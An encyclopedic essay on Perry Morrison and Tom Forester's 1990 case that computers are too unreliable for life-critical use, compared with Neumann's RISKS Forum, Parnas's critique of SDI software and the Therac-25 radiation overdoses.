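# Perry Morrison and Tom Forester on software failure, compared with other computing-risk critics of the 1980s

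## The authors, the RISKS Forum and the computing-risk debate of the 1980s

Perry Morrison and Tom Forester, two academics working in Australia, argued in 1990 that digital computers are inherently unreliable, that society had become dangerously dependent on them, and that they should not be used for life-critical work, where a failure can directly kill people. Some computer scientists had begun to give similar public warnings in the 1980s. Computers were by then helping to run telephone exchanges, aircraft, hospital equipment and the nuclear early warning system.

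Peter Neumann, an American computer scientist, had collected reports of computer failures for years, and in 1985 he founded the RISKS Forum, a moderated electronic digest on risks to the public from computers. The same year, David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He believed nobody could write trustworthy software for it. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the accident investigation became a standard case study in software safety.

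### Morrison, Forester and their works

Forester taught at Griffith University in Queensland and Morrison at the University of New England in New South Wales. Their main statement on software failure is "Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability", published in the British journal *Futures* in June 1990 (pp. 462–474). A Portuguese translation, *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, followed in Brazil in December 1991. In its abstract, Forester and Morrison (1990) argue that digital computers are unreliable because they are prone to total rather than partial failure and are too complex to test thoroughly before use.

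Morrison published "An Absence of Malice: Computers and Armageddon" in the journal *Prometheus* in 1984, a year before the RISKS Forum began. It is the only one of these works that he published alone, so the views in the later ones belong to both authors. Forester edited a 548-page anthology, *Computers in the Human Context* (1989), and in the same year wrote two pieces on software disasters for the newspaper *The Australian*.

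The pair's textbook, *Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing*, also came out in 1990, with a second edition in 1994. It covers much more than the article. One of its eight chapters deals with unreliable computers, and the others cover the computerized society, computer crime, software theft, hacking and viruses, privacy, artificial intelligence and the workplace (Thomas, in *Review of Computer Ethics*). Each chapter ends with a hypothetical case and questions for students. The reviewer, Jim Thomas of Northern Illinois University, admired the documentation but thought Morrison and Forester had simplified the hacking community. He noted that Morrison had by then moved to the University of Singapore. Mitcham (1995), in *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, called the book "a fast-paced read".

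### Basic concepts

A design fault is a mistake built into software or hardware, as opposed to wear or damage to a part. In an online supplement to his book *Computer-Related Risks*, Neumann (1999) recorded clear cases of both. Over Thanksgiving 1996, a blown fuse took out a large part of Iowa's emergency telephone system for three hours. In June of that year, an Ariane 5 rocket exploded after its guidance software failed to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one. The rocket's makers had reused the software from the Ariane 4 without testing it for the new rocket. Engineers can replace a blown fuse or install a spare, but a spare guidance computer running the same program contains the same mistake.

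Hardware has design faults too, so the difference is not the same as the one between software and hardware. Dick Mills, a reader of the RISKS Forum, made this point in its tenth-anniversary issue, *RISKS Digest 17.22* (1995). Mills imagined replacing each resistor on a circuit board with a tiny sealed computer programmed to behave like a resistor. Each simulator is more complex than the part it replaces, but all the simulators are alike and the wiring between them is unchanged, so the gap in complexity does not grow in proportion to the size of the board. Mills concluded that software need not be riskier than hardware built to the same design, and blamed its bad reputation on the way people structure it.

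Most analogue devices vary smoothly. If someone turns a dimmer switch slightly too far, the room becomes slightly too bright. A digital computer jumps between discrete internal states, and a tiny error can have an enormous effect. According to Neumann, an extra "&" in one router's code brought down the internet provider Netcom for more than 14 hours in June 1996. Analogue equipment can also fail abruptly, as fuses do, so the difference is only a tendency.

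Exhaustive testing means trying every possible input or internal state of a system, while ordinary testing tries a sample. It is impractical even for very small programs. A routine that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who checked a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years. Neumann observed in a 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *A Glitch in Our Computer Thinking*, that the number of cases in digital technology is always finite, however large, and that there are often shortcuts to a particular password or bug. He was warning about attackers, who need to find only one weakness. Such shortcuts are much less useful to a tester who wants to rule out every fault.

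A full test can also be impractical. Martin Moore wrote most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys errant missiles before they reach populated areas. In *RISKS-1.2* (1985), the second issue of the RISKS Forum digest, he pointed out that a complete test would mean blowing up a missile on purpose. He still judged the risk of failure acceptably low, citing the available techniques for fault-tolerant software and the quality of the system's designers. He was assessing his own work, however, and gave no figures. His position illustrates the wider argument over testing, in which the critics and their opponents agreed that complete tests were impossible but disagreed about how much confidence the remaining methods could give.

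Reliability is the likelihood that a system will do what its specification requires over a given period, while safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A lift that stops whenever a sensor gives an odd reading is unreliable but fairly safe. A program can also work exactly as written and still contribute to an accident. In August 1985 Neumann reported on a leak at a Union Carbide plant that injured 135 people. Nobody had yet programmed the plant's computer to recognize the chemical involved, aldicarb oxime, and the operator took the results to mean that a different gas was present. Neumann's account doesn't suggest that the computer malfunctioned.

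### Neumann and the RISKS Forum

Neumann studied mathematics at Harvard and joined Bell Laboratories in 1960. According to The Star's *Peter G. Neumann, who warned of computer security risks, dies at 93* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times obituary, he spent a decade there and became a key developer of Multics, an early operating system intended to let many users share a computer securely. In 1971 he moved to SRI International, a research institute in California. His work on Multics shaped his thinking. He told the journalist Simson Garfinkel in a 1993 interview for Wired that every time he tried to design a system with no weak links, new ones turned up (Garfinkel, *The Dean of Disaster*).

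In 1976 Neumann became the founding editor of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computing professionals. He held the post until 1993. Spafford and Garfinkel (2026), in *In Memoriam*, trace the RISKS Forum to a column on computer mishaps in that newsletter. Some members of ACM's council wanted the society to condemn SDI, the missile defence programme, as too risky, and the rest would not agree. As a compromise, ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, asked Neumann to chair its Committee on Computers and Public Policy and to set up a public forum on computer risks. In February 1985 Goldberg published a letter to members about society's "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers", quoted in *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015), a MetaFilter post for the forum's thirtieth birthday. Society's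 dependence on computers was therefore on the forum's agenda from the start, five years before Forester and Morrison made it half of their title.

The first issue of the RISKS Forum went out on 1 August 1985. According to the summary in the forum's *RISKS-1.46* (1986), it contained a resolution of the ACM council, a list of incidents taken from *Software Engineering Notes*, and a good deal about SDI and Parnas. Peter Denning, who sat on the council that approved the forum, later recalled fears that a few people would monopolize the discussion and that interest would die out within a couple of years. Neither came true. In 1993 Neumann put the readership at probably around 100,000, though he admitted he had no way of knowing.

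Readers e-mailed reports to Neumann, and he found others in newspapers. He chose what to include, grouped the messages into issues and added comments in square brackets, signed PGN. Under the rules in place by 1995, contributions were supposed to be "relevant, sound, in good taste, objective, cogent, coherent, concise, and nonrepetitious". Contributors had to give their names. Neumann could reprint their messages in *Software Engineering Notes* unless they objected, so the same incident could reach different readers on the network and in print.

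He also kept a classified index with a one-line summary of each case. The 2015 version, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015), sorts the cases by field, such as space, commercial aviation, medicine and elections, and marks each with symbols for its consequences and causes. An exclamation mark stands for loss of life, "f" for a flaw in design or implementation, and "m" for a hardware malfunction. Other letters mark accidental misuse, deliberate misuse and confusion at the human-machine interface. Many entries carry several letters, because Neumann seldom traced an accident to the machine alone.

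Neumann moderated the forum for 41 years. The last issue, volume 34, number 91, appeared on 12 April 2026, and he died on 17 May, aged 93, as Spafford and Garfinkel record. According to a notice of 25 August on *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*, a group of his friends and fellow researchers was exploring ways for the community to continue. No new issue had been published by then.

### What a collection of failures can show

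Such a collection is good at showing that a kind of failure happens and how it comes about. Neumann's favourite example was the 1980 collapse of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A couple of design flaws and a few bits lost in the hardware led one node to contaminate its neighbours, until every node in the network ran out of memory. Ten years later, a bug in AT&T's telephone network spread a control signal that repeatedly brought down each node. Anyone who read both reports could see that the mechanism was the same. The files also show wider repetition. In 1999 Neumann found many new instances of old problems and relatively few new types.

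The collection cannot show how often computers fail, because it has no count of the systems that ran for years without trouble and because failures reached it unevenly. In 1985 a reader, Scott Rose, noticed that nobody had written in about a severed cable that had disrupted air traffic control at Aurora, Illinois, and led to several close calls. He suspected that everyone had assumed somebody else would report it. Neumann also knew of cases that had never become public. These gaps make the total too low, while a preference for bad news makes failures seem more common. Neumann acknowledged that failures predominated in the index and answered complaints about this by asking for success stories, adding that there seemed to be very few real ones.

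The entries also vary in quality. Neumann marked a few as possibly bogus and left the cause of others open. He could not decide, for example, whether a malfunction or a flaw caused a crash that cost the airline Comair $20 million. One reader of the first issue objected to an item about a Chinese engineer headed "Jealous Computer Zaps its Creator". Neumann replied that an engineer did appear to have been electrocuted, and that he sometimes indulged in levity as editor of *Software Engineering Notes*.

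The limits of the forum's record matter most to Forester and Morrison's recommendation in the case of deaths. Jonathan Jacky, who wrote on software in medical equipment, said in an "Inside RISKS" column for Communications of the ACM that the forum had very few documented deaths or serious injuries unequivocally attributable to the design of a computer system. He named the radiation therapy accidents of 1985 to 1987 as the tragic exception. Raymond Turney, writing in the anniversary issue, inferred from the small number of such reports that computers added little to the overall danger of flying or of medical treatment. He conceded that this assumed the reports were a realistic sample, which nobody had shown. The forum's files therefore could not establish whether computers had made dangerous work more or less dangerous.

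### Neumann on trusting computers

Neumann wrote in 1988 that people mistakenly credit computers with human intelligence and also "deify them and endow them with infallibility". He saw no complete protection against malfunction or misuse, and recommended sounder design, better laws and a better-educated public as partial remedies.

When Garfinkel asked him in 1993 whether we can trust computers, he said "we might have a chance" if several conditions were met. The requirements would have to be known in advance and correct, the design would have to match them, and gifted people would have to build the system and then operate it without forgetting its purpose. The users would also have to be fairly intelligent.

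Extra safeguards were not an easy solution, because they add complexity. Neumann said that in quite a few systems, more than half of the code exists to manage redundancy, the backups for when something breaks. Much of that code never runs in normal operation and so goes untested. He preferred simple systems and experienced people, and he doubted that licensing programmers would help, since exams tend to certify minimal skill and cannot measure imagination or caution. On life-critical uses, he said only that he was "kind of skeptical" of some of the really critical ones. Forester and Morrison had gone much further three years earlier, recommending that computers be generally excluded from such uses.

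### The sources of the 1990 article

Forester and Morrison presented their argument as a departure from previous writers, so it matters whom they had read. Of the 59 entries in their bibliography, eight cite the RISKS Forum or *Software Engineering Notes*, and one of those eight covers nine issues of the newsletter. The most recent forum material they cite dates from June and July 1989. For two items, a 1979 report by the US government's audit office and a magazine story about air force software contractors, they cite the newsletter's account of the original.

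About 25 further entries come from newspapers, news magazines and the trade press. Much of the documentary material therefore came from the kinds of source Neumann also used, and it has the same weaknesses. The 1990 article and the RISKS Forum both describe computer failures as common, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

For theory, Morrison and Forester drew on other sources. They list a collection of Parnas's papers from 1985 and, by title only, his *American Scientist* article on SDI software. They also cite "Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War" (1987) by the computer scientist Alan Borning, and a 1989 magazine article by Jacky on software errors that endanger lives. The list includes *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of why serious accidents are to be expected in complex, tightly linked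 technologies such as nuclear plants. It also includes "Can You Count on Computers?", a 1989 *New Scientist* article by Pete Mellor, who took part in the 1990 RISKS Forum debate over Morrison and Forester's own article. A reference list does not show how much they relied on each work, but the citations of Parnas are enough to raise doubts about how new their argument was.

The other half of the title, social vulnerability, has separate origins. Forester and Morrison used the term to mean a whole society's exposure to harm because it depends on systems that can fail. Swedish government reports had dealt with the vulnerability of the computerized society in 1978 and 1979, years before the RISKS Forum began. The bibliography includes these reports, a 1981 notice of an OECD workshop and a 1984 study for the European Community. It also includes a Japanese paper on the economic effects of a cable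 fire at a Tokyo telephone office, a physical accident that better programming would not have prevented.

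## Forester and Morrison's case that computers are unreliable and society is exposed

The fullest openly available account of the 1990 article is a synopsis by Pete Mellor of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, in the RISKS Digest of 31 August 1990. Mellor quoted the abstract and conclusion in full, including the recommendation, and summarized the rest, which contains most of the argument. He kept his criticisms for a separate message.

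### Why computers fail

By Mellor's account, Forester and Morrison sorted system failures by cause. Some come from outside, such as floods and fires, and some from human error or misuse. Many more, they said, come from a malfunction of the computer itself. Hardware failures are usually caused by a chip, as in June 1980, when a false warning of missile attack reached the US Strategic Air Command. Controllers ordered bomber crews to start their engines, then cancelled the alert after just over three minutes.

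Forester and Morrison blamed most malfunctions on software, however. They gave examples from the military, space flight, air traffic control, medicine and finance. They also cited reports by the firms Price Waterhouse and Logica estimating that software failure cost British industry $900 million a year. Neither the estimate, which measures money lost, nor the examples, which came largely from the press, can establish which cause of failure is the most common, so the claim that malfunctions outnumber human mistakes is one of the weaker parts of the article.

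Forester and Morrison also argued that computers are unreliable because of how digital machines work. A digital computer moves from one internal state to the next, and each state depends on the one before. Suppose a program that runs a pump stores a 1 when a valve is open and a 0 when it is closed. If it stores a 1 while the valve is closed, it may start the pump against the closed valve even though every later instruction works correctly. Forester and Morrison concluded that a single incorrect state can lead to sudden erratic behaviour or total failure. Their examples were the Therac-25 and a series of Black Hawk army helicopter crashes.

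Forester and Morrison emphasised that analogue devices mostly vary smoothly, so they seldom jump from working perfectly to failing completely. The number of states alone cannot explain this difference from digital computers, because an analogue device has infinitely many.

Smooth variation also makes testing easier. An engineer who has loaded a beam with one tonne and then with two can be fairly sure how it will behave at one and a half. The same inference is unsafe for a program, because a value in between may trigger a faulty instruction that the others never reach. A tester would have to try every possible state, and a computer has billions, any of which may contain an error. Forester and Morrison illustrated the problem with a system monitoring 100 on-off signals, and thought it impossible even to know all the states in advance.

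Forester and Morrison also did not expect repairs to solve the problem, because attempts to correct a program often introduce new errors. Each correction produces a slightly different program, which nobody can test exhaustively either.

Forester and Morrison found further evidence in the industry's contracts, which provided software without a warranty or with an explicit disclaimer. This fits their argument, since a company can hardly guarantee software it cannot fully test. But a company with careless programmers would also have reason to disclaim liability.

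### The remedies they examined

Engineers traditionally assessed a system's reliability by counting its failures over a period and estimating the probability of another. Mellor favoured applying such statistics to software. On this approach, a program with many bugs that rarely cause trouble may be more acceptable than one with a few that constantly do. Forester and Morrison saw this as confirmation that programming was a "black art", creative but hit and miss. They added that nobody regulated the work or required programmers to have a minimum education.

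According to the synopsis in the RISKS Digest, Forester and Morrison thought that neither of two software engineering methods, structured programming and programming environments, would bring the tenfold improvement needed. Structured programming restricts programmers to a few standard ways of arranging instructions, usually in a high-level language that is easier to read than machine code. Programming environments are sets of tools that track versions and changes so that, for example, two programmers do not correct different copies of the same file.

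Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program, or an intermediate specification from which it is derived, is correct. Forester and Morrison objected that it worked only for small programs. They also considered "proof of correctness" a misleading name and preferred "proof of relative consistency", because a proof shows only that the code agrees with its specification. It does not cover situations that the specification's writers failed to foresee. A proof would not have revealed, for instance, that the Union Carbide plant's computer could not recognize the chemical that leaked.

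They also considered the management of programmers. Mellor's synopsis contains only the general verdict that existing techniques "do not as yet provide software of assured quality and reliability", with no separate objection to this one.

Britain's draft defence standard 00-55, which the Ministry of Defence published in May 1989, was a procurement rule that would have made formal methods compulsory for safety-critical military software. Forester and Morrison expected it to begin changing the unregulated state of programming. They noted that the US Department of Defense was doing nothing similar, although the International Civil Aviation Organization planned to adopt formal methods. In their abstract, however, they judged that none of the institutional attempts to improve reliability was yet adequate. The standard was still a draft, and their doubts about formal proof would apply to any rule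 that required it.

### The recommendation and the question of blame

The abstract ends with an unconditional recommendation against using computers in life-critical applications. The conclusion, as quoted in the RISKS Digest, is more qualified. Forester and Morrison write there that computers "should not be entrusted with life-critical applications now", and should be in the future only "if reliability improves dramatically". They were therefore asking for an indefinite suspension rather than a permanent ban.

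This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computers are *inherently* unreliable. If digital computers are by nature prone to sudden total failure and too complex to test fully, better methods can make failures rarer but can never rule them out. The practical question is then how rare failures need to be, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion contains a figure.

Forester and Morrison ended with ethical questions that they left open. They asked whether engineers who build life-critical systems should be more honest about the dangers, and whether a programmer is guilty of manslaughter, malpractice, or neither if a patient dies on the operating table because of faulty software. They also asked what the ethical status of warranties and disclaimers is, and why the computer industry, almost alone, can sell products that it cannot guarantee against failure.

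Their own argument makes it hard to say whether the programmer has committed malpractice. Malpractice usually means falling short of a profession's standards, and they had just described programming as a trade with no minimum standards of education. If nobody can find every fault, even a careful programmer may write the one that kills a patient. Whoever decided to use a computer for the job would then share the responsibility. Forester and Morrison wanted governments, buyers and the public to take up these questions urgently, because they thought vendors "most unlikely to publicize the serious shortcomings of their products".

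Forester and Morrison's textbook, *Computer Ethics*, introduced students to the subject in a chapter called "Unreliable Computers". Thomas found the book's title in some ways misleading, since the book also dealt with the risks of relying too heavily on computers. In Thomas's reading, they argued that society had yet to confront either malfunctions or human misuse, and that government policy and social attitudes had fallen far behind the technology.

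### Society's exposure to failure

Forester and Morrison opened the article with a series of disasters, several of which had little to do with faulty programs. In November 1987 a saboteur cut telephone cables in Sydney, interrupting a large proportion of the city's telephone service, according to Kearton and Martin's *Technological Vulnerability* (1989). In November 1984 a fire broke out at the Setagaya telephone office in Tokyo. Forester and Morrison listed a Japanese study of the fire with the phrase "the Achilles heel of the Information Society" in its title.

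In the Exxon case, from July 1989, computer files about the Alaskan oil spill were overwritten. The bibliography includes a report from *The Australian* headed "Exxon man destroys oil spill documents", so the newspaper attributed the loss to a person rather than a malfunction.

The software did fail at the Bank of New York in November 1985. The bank, which handled large volumes of US government securities, could still receive them and pay for them, but it could not deliver them to buyers and collect the money, so it had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve.

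Brian Martin, a social scientist at the University of Wollongong in New South Wales, distinguished technological risk from technological vulnerability, which helps to sort these cases. In *Technological vulnerability*, Martin (1996) defined technological risk as the danger that a system poses to the public, whether through a breakdown or in normal operation. He defined technological vulnerability as the chance that an outside event will stop a whole system from serving its purpose. A system that can keep going through such an event is resilient.

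The Sydney sabotage is a clear case of vulnerability in this sense. The Bank of New York failure began in the bank's own computer system, so it was an internal breakdown for the bank but an outside event for a securities dealer who relied on the bank. Martin also counted the people who run a system as part of it, which would make the Exxon employee's action internal. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

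Forester and Morrison's term "social vulnerability" covers both internal and external causes. This allowed them to show how many ways society could lose a vital service, but the different causes call for different remedies. Better programming might have spared the Bank of New York from needing its loan, for example, but it would not have protected Sydney's cables.

Kearton and Martin looked for remedies in the organization of society. They suggested spreading production over more sites, keeping several ways of doing the same job, choosing systems that are simple to repair, and involving the public in planning. In their main example, an attacker could disable Australia's three large steelworks much more easily than 30 small mills. The same reasoning supports using separate telephone exchanges and cable routes to protect against sabotage and fire. Separation helps less against a design fault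 that all the exchanges share.

They also described how dependence on computers grows. A steelworks that loses its computers can return to manual methods if it hires more workers, but this becomes harder as computerization continues. This supports the claim that society was becoming more exposed, even if computers were no less reliable than before. Postponing a decision to keep computers out of a job may also make that decision much more expensive.

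The recommendation against life-critical computing covers only part of this exposure. Martin observed that a software error in a radiotherapy machine harms one patient, or at most a series of patients, while other technological failures affect whole populations. The recommendation would protect the radiotherapy patient but leave a bank's securities system in place, and a hospital that followed it could still lose its telephones.

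### Earlier work on the vulnerable society

The Swedish government had taken up the subject more than a decade earlier. On 28 April 1977 it authorized the defence minister to appoint a committee of up to eight members to investigate the vulnerability of computer systems and propose ways of reducing it. The committee, Sårbarhetskommittén, published its final report, *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Automatic data processing and the vulnerability of society"), in 1979. Giving the task to the defence minister suggests that the government saw computers partly as a matter of national defence. Forester and Morrison also listed a May 1981 notice headed "OECD workshop stresses dependency on computers".

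Ware (1981) did not share the concern and replied to the Swedish work in *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, a RAND Corporation publication. Ware regarded the argument that "a computer is different" as mythology in many instances, and thought that it obscured the main issues. In Ware's view, national vulnerabilities, such as communication circuits that pass through many countries, had technological or other answers. Forester and Morrison's argument about discrete states is an argument that a computer is different. However, Ware was discussing privacy and the movement of data across borders, so the reply does not settle whether digital machines fail in a special way.

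*Resiliency of the computerized society* (1983), a conference paper, examined whether computerization had created a new vulnerability or whether society could absorb large disruptions without grave and lasting consequences. The Bank of New York case, two years later, gives some support to both views. A software fault at one bank created a gap of billions of dollars in a day, but an existing institution, the Federal Reserve, was able to cover it.

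Forester and Morrison complained that previous studies had failed to highlight hardware and software failure as a source of trouble. The complaint seems too sweeping, because their own bibliography lists Hoffman and Moran's *Societal vulnerability to computer system failures* (1986). The title alone shows that Hoffman and Moran had linked such failures to society's vulnerability four years earlier. Forester and Morrison could still claim to offer a new explanation, that the failures followed from the nature of digital machines.

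Morrison's 1984 article, "An Absence of Malice: Computers and Armageddon", belongs to a related debate. Kearton and Martin cited it, along with articles by Borning and by Hoffman and Moran, in a passage about computers in the systems for launching a nuclear attack or guarding against one. The passage also mentions wider concern about accidental nuclear war, and Morrison's title fits the idea of a war that nobody intended. The citation shows that Morrison was writing about computers and nuclear war six years before the joint article, but it does not show that he already believed computers were inherently unreliable or wanted to exclude them from life-critical work.

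### Artificial intelligence

Forester and Morrison also applied their argument to artificial intelligence. According to the RISKS Digest, they reported that Julie Engle died after an automated dispensing machine prescribed an overdose of painkiller. They presented the machine as a fairly simple AI system and asked what could happen with the complex ones people were then planning.

The Engle case is weak evidence on so large a question. Forester and Morrison's bibliography includes a report from *The Australian* of 8 September 1987 headed "Dispute over drug death". If this was their source for the case, the cause of the death was still in dispute at the time. A machine that dispenses painkillers is AI only in a loose sense, and one death cannot show whether the fault lay in the program, in the instructions staff gave it, or in their supervision of the patient. The case does illustrate that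 even a simple system can be dangerous when people let it control a drug.

The textbook has a separate chapter, "AI and Expert Systems", on artificial intelligence and programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, for example to suggest a diagnosis. Thomas, whose review is mostly about hacking and software piracy, described the subject only as the social implications of artificial intelligence. The article's bibliography lists a 1986 item from *Software Engineering Notes* on AI in medical diagnosis and aviation.

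## Parnas on missile-defence software and the Therac-25 investigation

In 1985 David Parnas, the software engineer who resigned from a Pentagon panel on missile defence, explained why software is unreliable by contrasting discrete-state systems with analogue ones. Forester and Morrison later gave a similar explanation of sudden digital failure, but they used it against life-critical computing in general, while Parnas had used it against one weapons system.

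### Why Parnas would not trust the software

The panel advised the office in charge of SDI on "battle management", the computing that would connect sensors and weapons. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the office had invited him to join in May 1985 and paid its advisers $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* published them in full, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them in December. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had no general objection to weapons work. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

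President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas judged the project by that standard. The software would have to detect an attack, plot the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, control the weapons and check whether each shot had succeeded. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys they had never observed, and the enemy could change some of those missiles and decoys on the day of battle.

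An attacker could also destroy parts of the computer network. Engineers had built programs that kept working after losing components, but in Parnas's experience these succeeded only when failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, and when the system had spare capacity and missed deadlines were tolerable. A missile defence under attack would meet none of these conditions.

Nobody could test the system realistically either. Even small changes to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and bugs still appeared in combat. Programmers corrected them in the field, flying to navy ships by helicopter and leaving debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would be over before programmers could fix the software.

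Parnas thought ordinary software became usable only through trial and error. Companies released a program once the rate of new errors had fallen to a level managers could accept, and users learned to avoid the remaining bugs. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) based his case on the claim that actual use could never verify that the SDI software was correct.

Parnas did not expect research to solve the problem. In 1977 two US Navy research centres had asked him to build a second version of an existing navy program using the best academic methods. The project was meant to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. It had shown that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that designers needed experience of similar systems to apply them well. Nobody had such experience of missile defence. Mathematical proof offered little help, since the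 programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack.

Parnas also distrusted artificial intelligence built from human experts' rules of thumb. Programmers added a new rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules did not cover, which made the program hard to understand or predict. This is a stronger argument than Forester and Morrison's example of the painkiller machine, because it identifies a weakness in the method and does not depend on a disputed death.

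### The argument about discrete states

Parnas pointed out that engineers can use the mathematics of continuous functions to rule out surprises in an analogue system that varies smoothly. Before computers, discrete-state machines had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer circuits have a great many states, but they consist largely of copies of small parts that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

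On this view, the circuit board Dick Mills later imagined, with identical tiny computers in place of resistors, is unusual because most software does not consist of identical copies.

Parnas also anticipated Forester and Morrison on several smaller points. He mentioned the industry's disclaimers of warranty, the poor mathematical training of most programmers and the new errors that corrections introduce, and he expected only modest gains from programming environments. Since Forester and Morrison listed his article, they can hardly claim the technical explanation as their own. Their contribution lies more in connecting that explanation with society's dependence on computers, and in the breadth of their recommendation.

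Parnas's version gives that recommendation less support. He treated design errors in hardware as exceptional, whereas Forester and Morrison called digital computers unreliable in general. He also accepted that plenty of software was reliable enough to use after testing and correction. The bibliography site researchr lists "Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software", which Parnas, John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan published in June 1990, the same month as Forester and Morrison's article. Its title is slight evidence that he thought people should assess such software case by case. The 1985 essays are clearer evidence, because he said there that his conclusions rested on "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort".

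### The defenders of SDI

The rest of the panel, reporting in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group, conceded much of Parnas's case in *Summer Study 1985*. They agreed that software of this size would contain errors, that nobody could test it at full scale short of war, and that neither program verification nor artificial intelligence would be sufficient alone. They criticized contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. They still concluded that the software was feasible with technology that engineers could develop within several years, provided the designers chose the right overall structure.

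The Eastport group favoured dividing the satellites into battle groups that would act largely independently. It found that in some cases, such as preventing two weapons from firing at the same target, tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent. Loose coordination would keep the software simpler and easier to test. The group hoped to judge a missile defence by testing parts of it and running many simulations, much as planners judge missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, they can estimate how a whole force would perform, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argued for many small, dispersed computers.

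Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs. According to the press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories and Danny Cohen of the Eastport group vigorously disputed his arguments.

Parnas had the stronger argument about testing in this exchange. Every battle group would face the same unfamiliar decoys, and a test of one group could not include decoys that nobody had seen. The comparison with missiles requires the groups to fail independently, but groups running the same program would share its design faults. The Eastport design does offer some protection against an error that spreads from one computer to the next, as happened in the ARPAnet collapse of 1980.

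The two sides also had different standards of success. The Eastport group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they could still be useful by making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, which even an unreliable defence might do. Parnas took the purpose of the project to be allowing the United States to give up nuclear deterrence, and an unreliable defence would not allow that. After Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, wrote to *Science* in 1986, Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that each was responding to "his own concerns" and that proposing national policy had never been the panel's job.

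In a letter of 31 July 1985, John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to support the campaign against SDI (McCarthy 1985). In September, in his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he recalled telling a press conference that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing and debugging a program for any particular task. But Parnas argued that nobody could be confident the program worked before its first real use. That argument did not need such a principle, and it left open the possibility that the program would have worked. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the system, so the dispute never had a practical test.

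### The six Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had the history of daily use that a missile defence would lack, and it still killed patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed what went wrong from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about AECL's management or software development, so they inferred much of it from letters and testimony.

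The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

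A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (units of absorbed radiation). The dose estimates for the six accidents are uncertain because the dose varied greatly between machines when clinics simulated the faults.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
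| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | The patient died of cancer in November; the radiation had destroyed a hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in 1987 | The patient needed skin grafts and survived with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | The patient died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads | The patient died three weeks later |
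| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | The patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

### The faults at Tyler and Yakima

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. Meanwhile, the program was taking about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays.

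Another part of the program, running at the same time, did register the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine could then combine X-ray beam settings with the electron turntable position. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of concurrent tasks.

The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the reading was far too low. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to proceed, just as the patient was trying to get off the table. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was disconnected and the intercom was broken.

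After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message. They found that it appeared only if they made the correction quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

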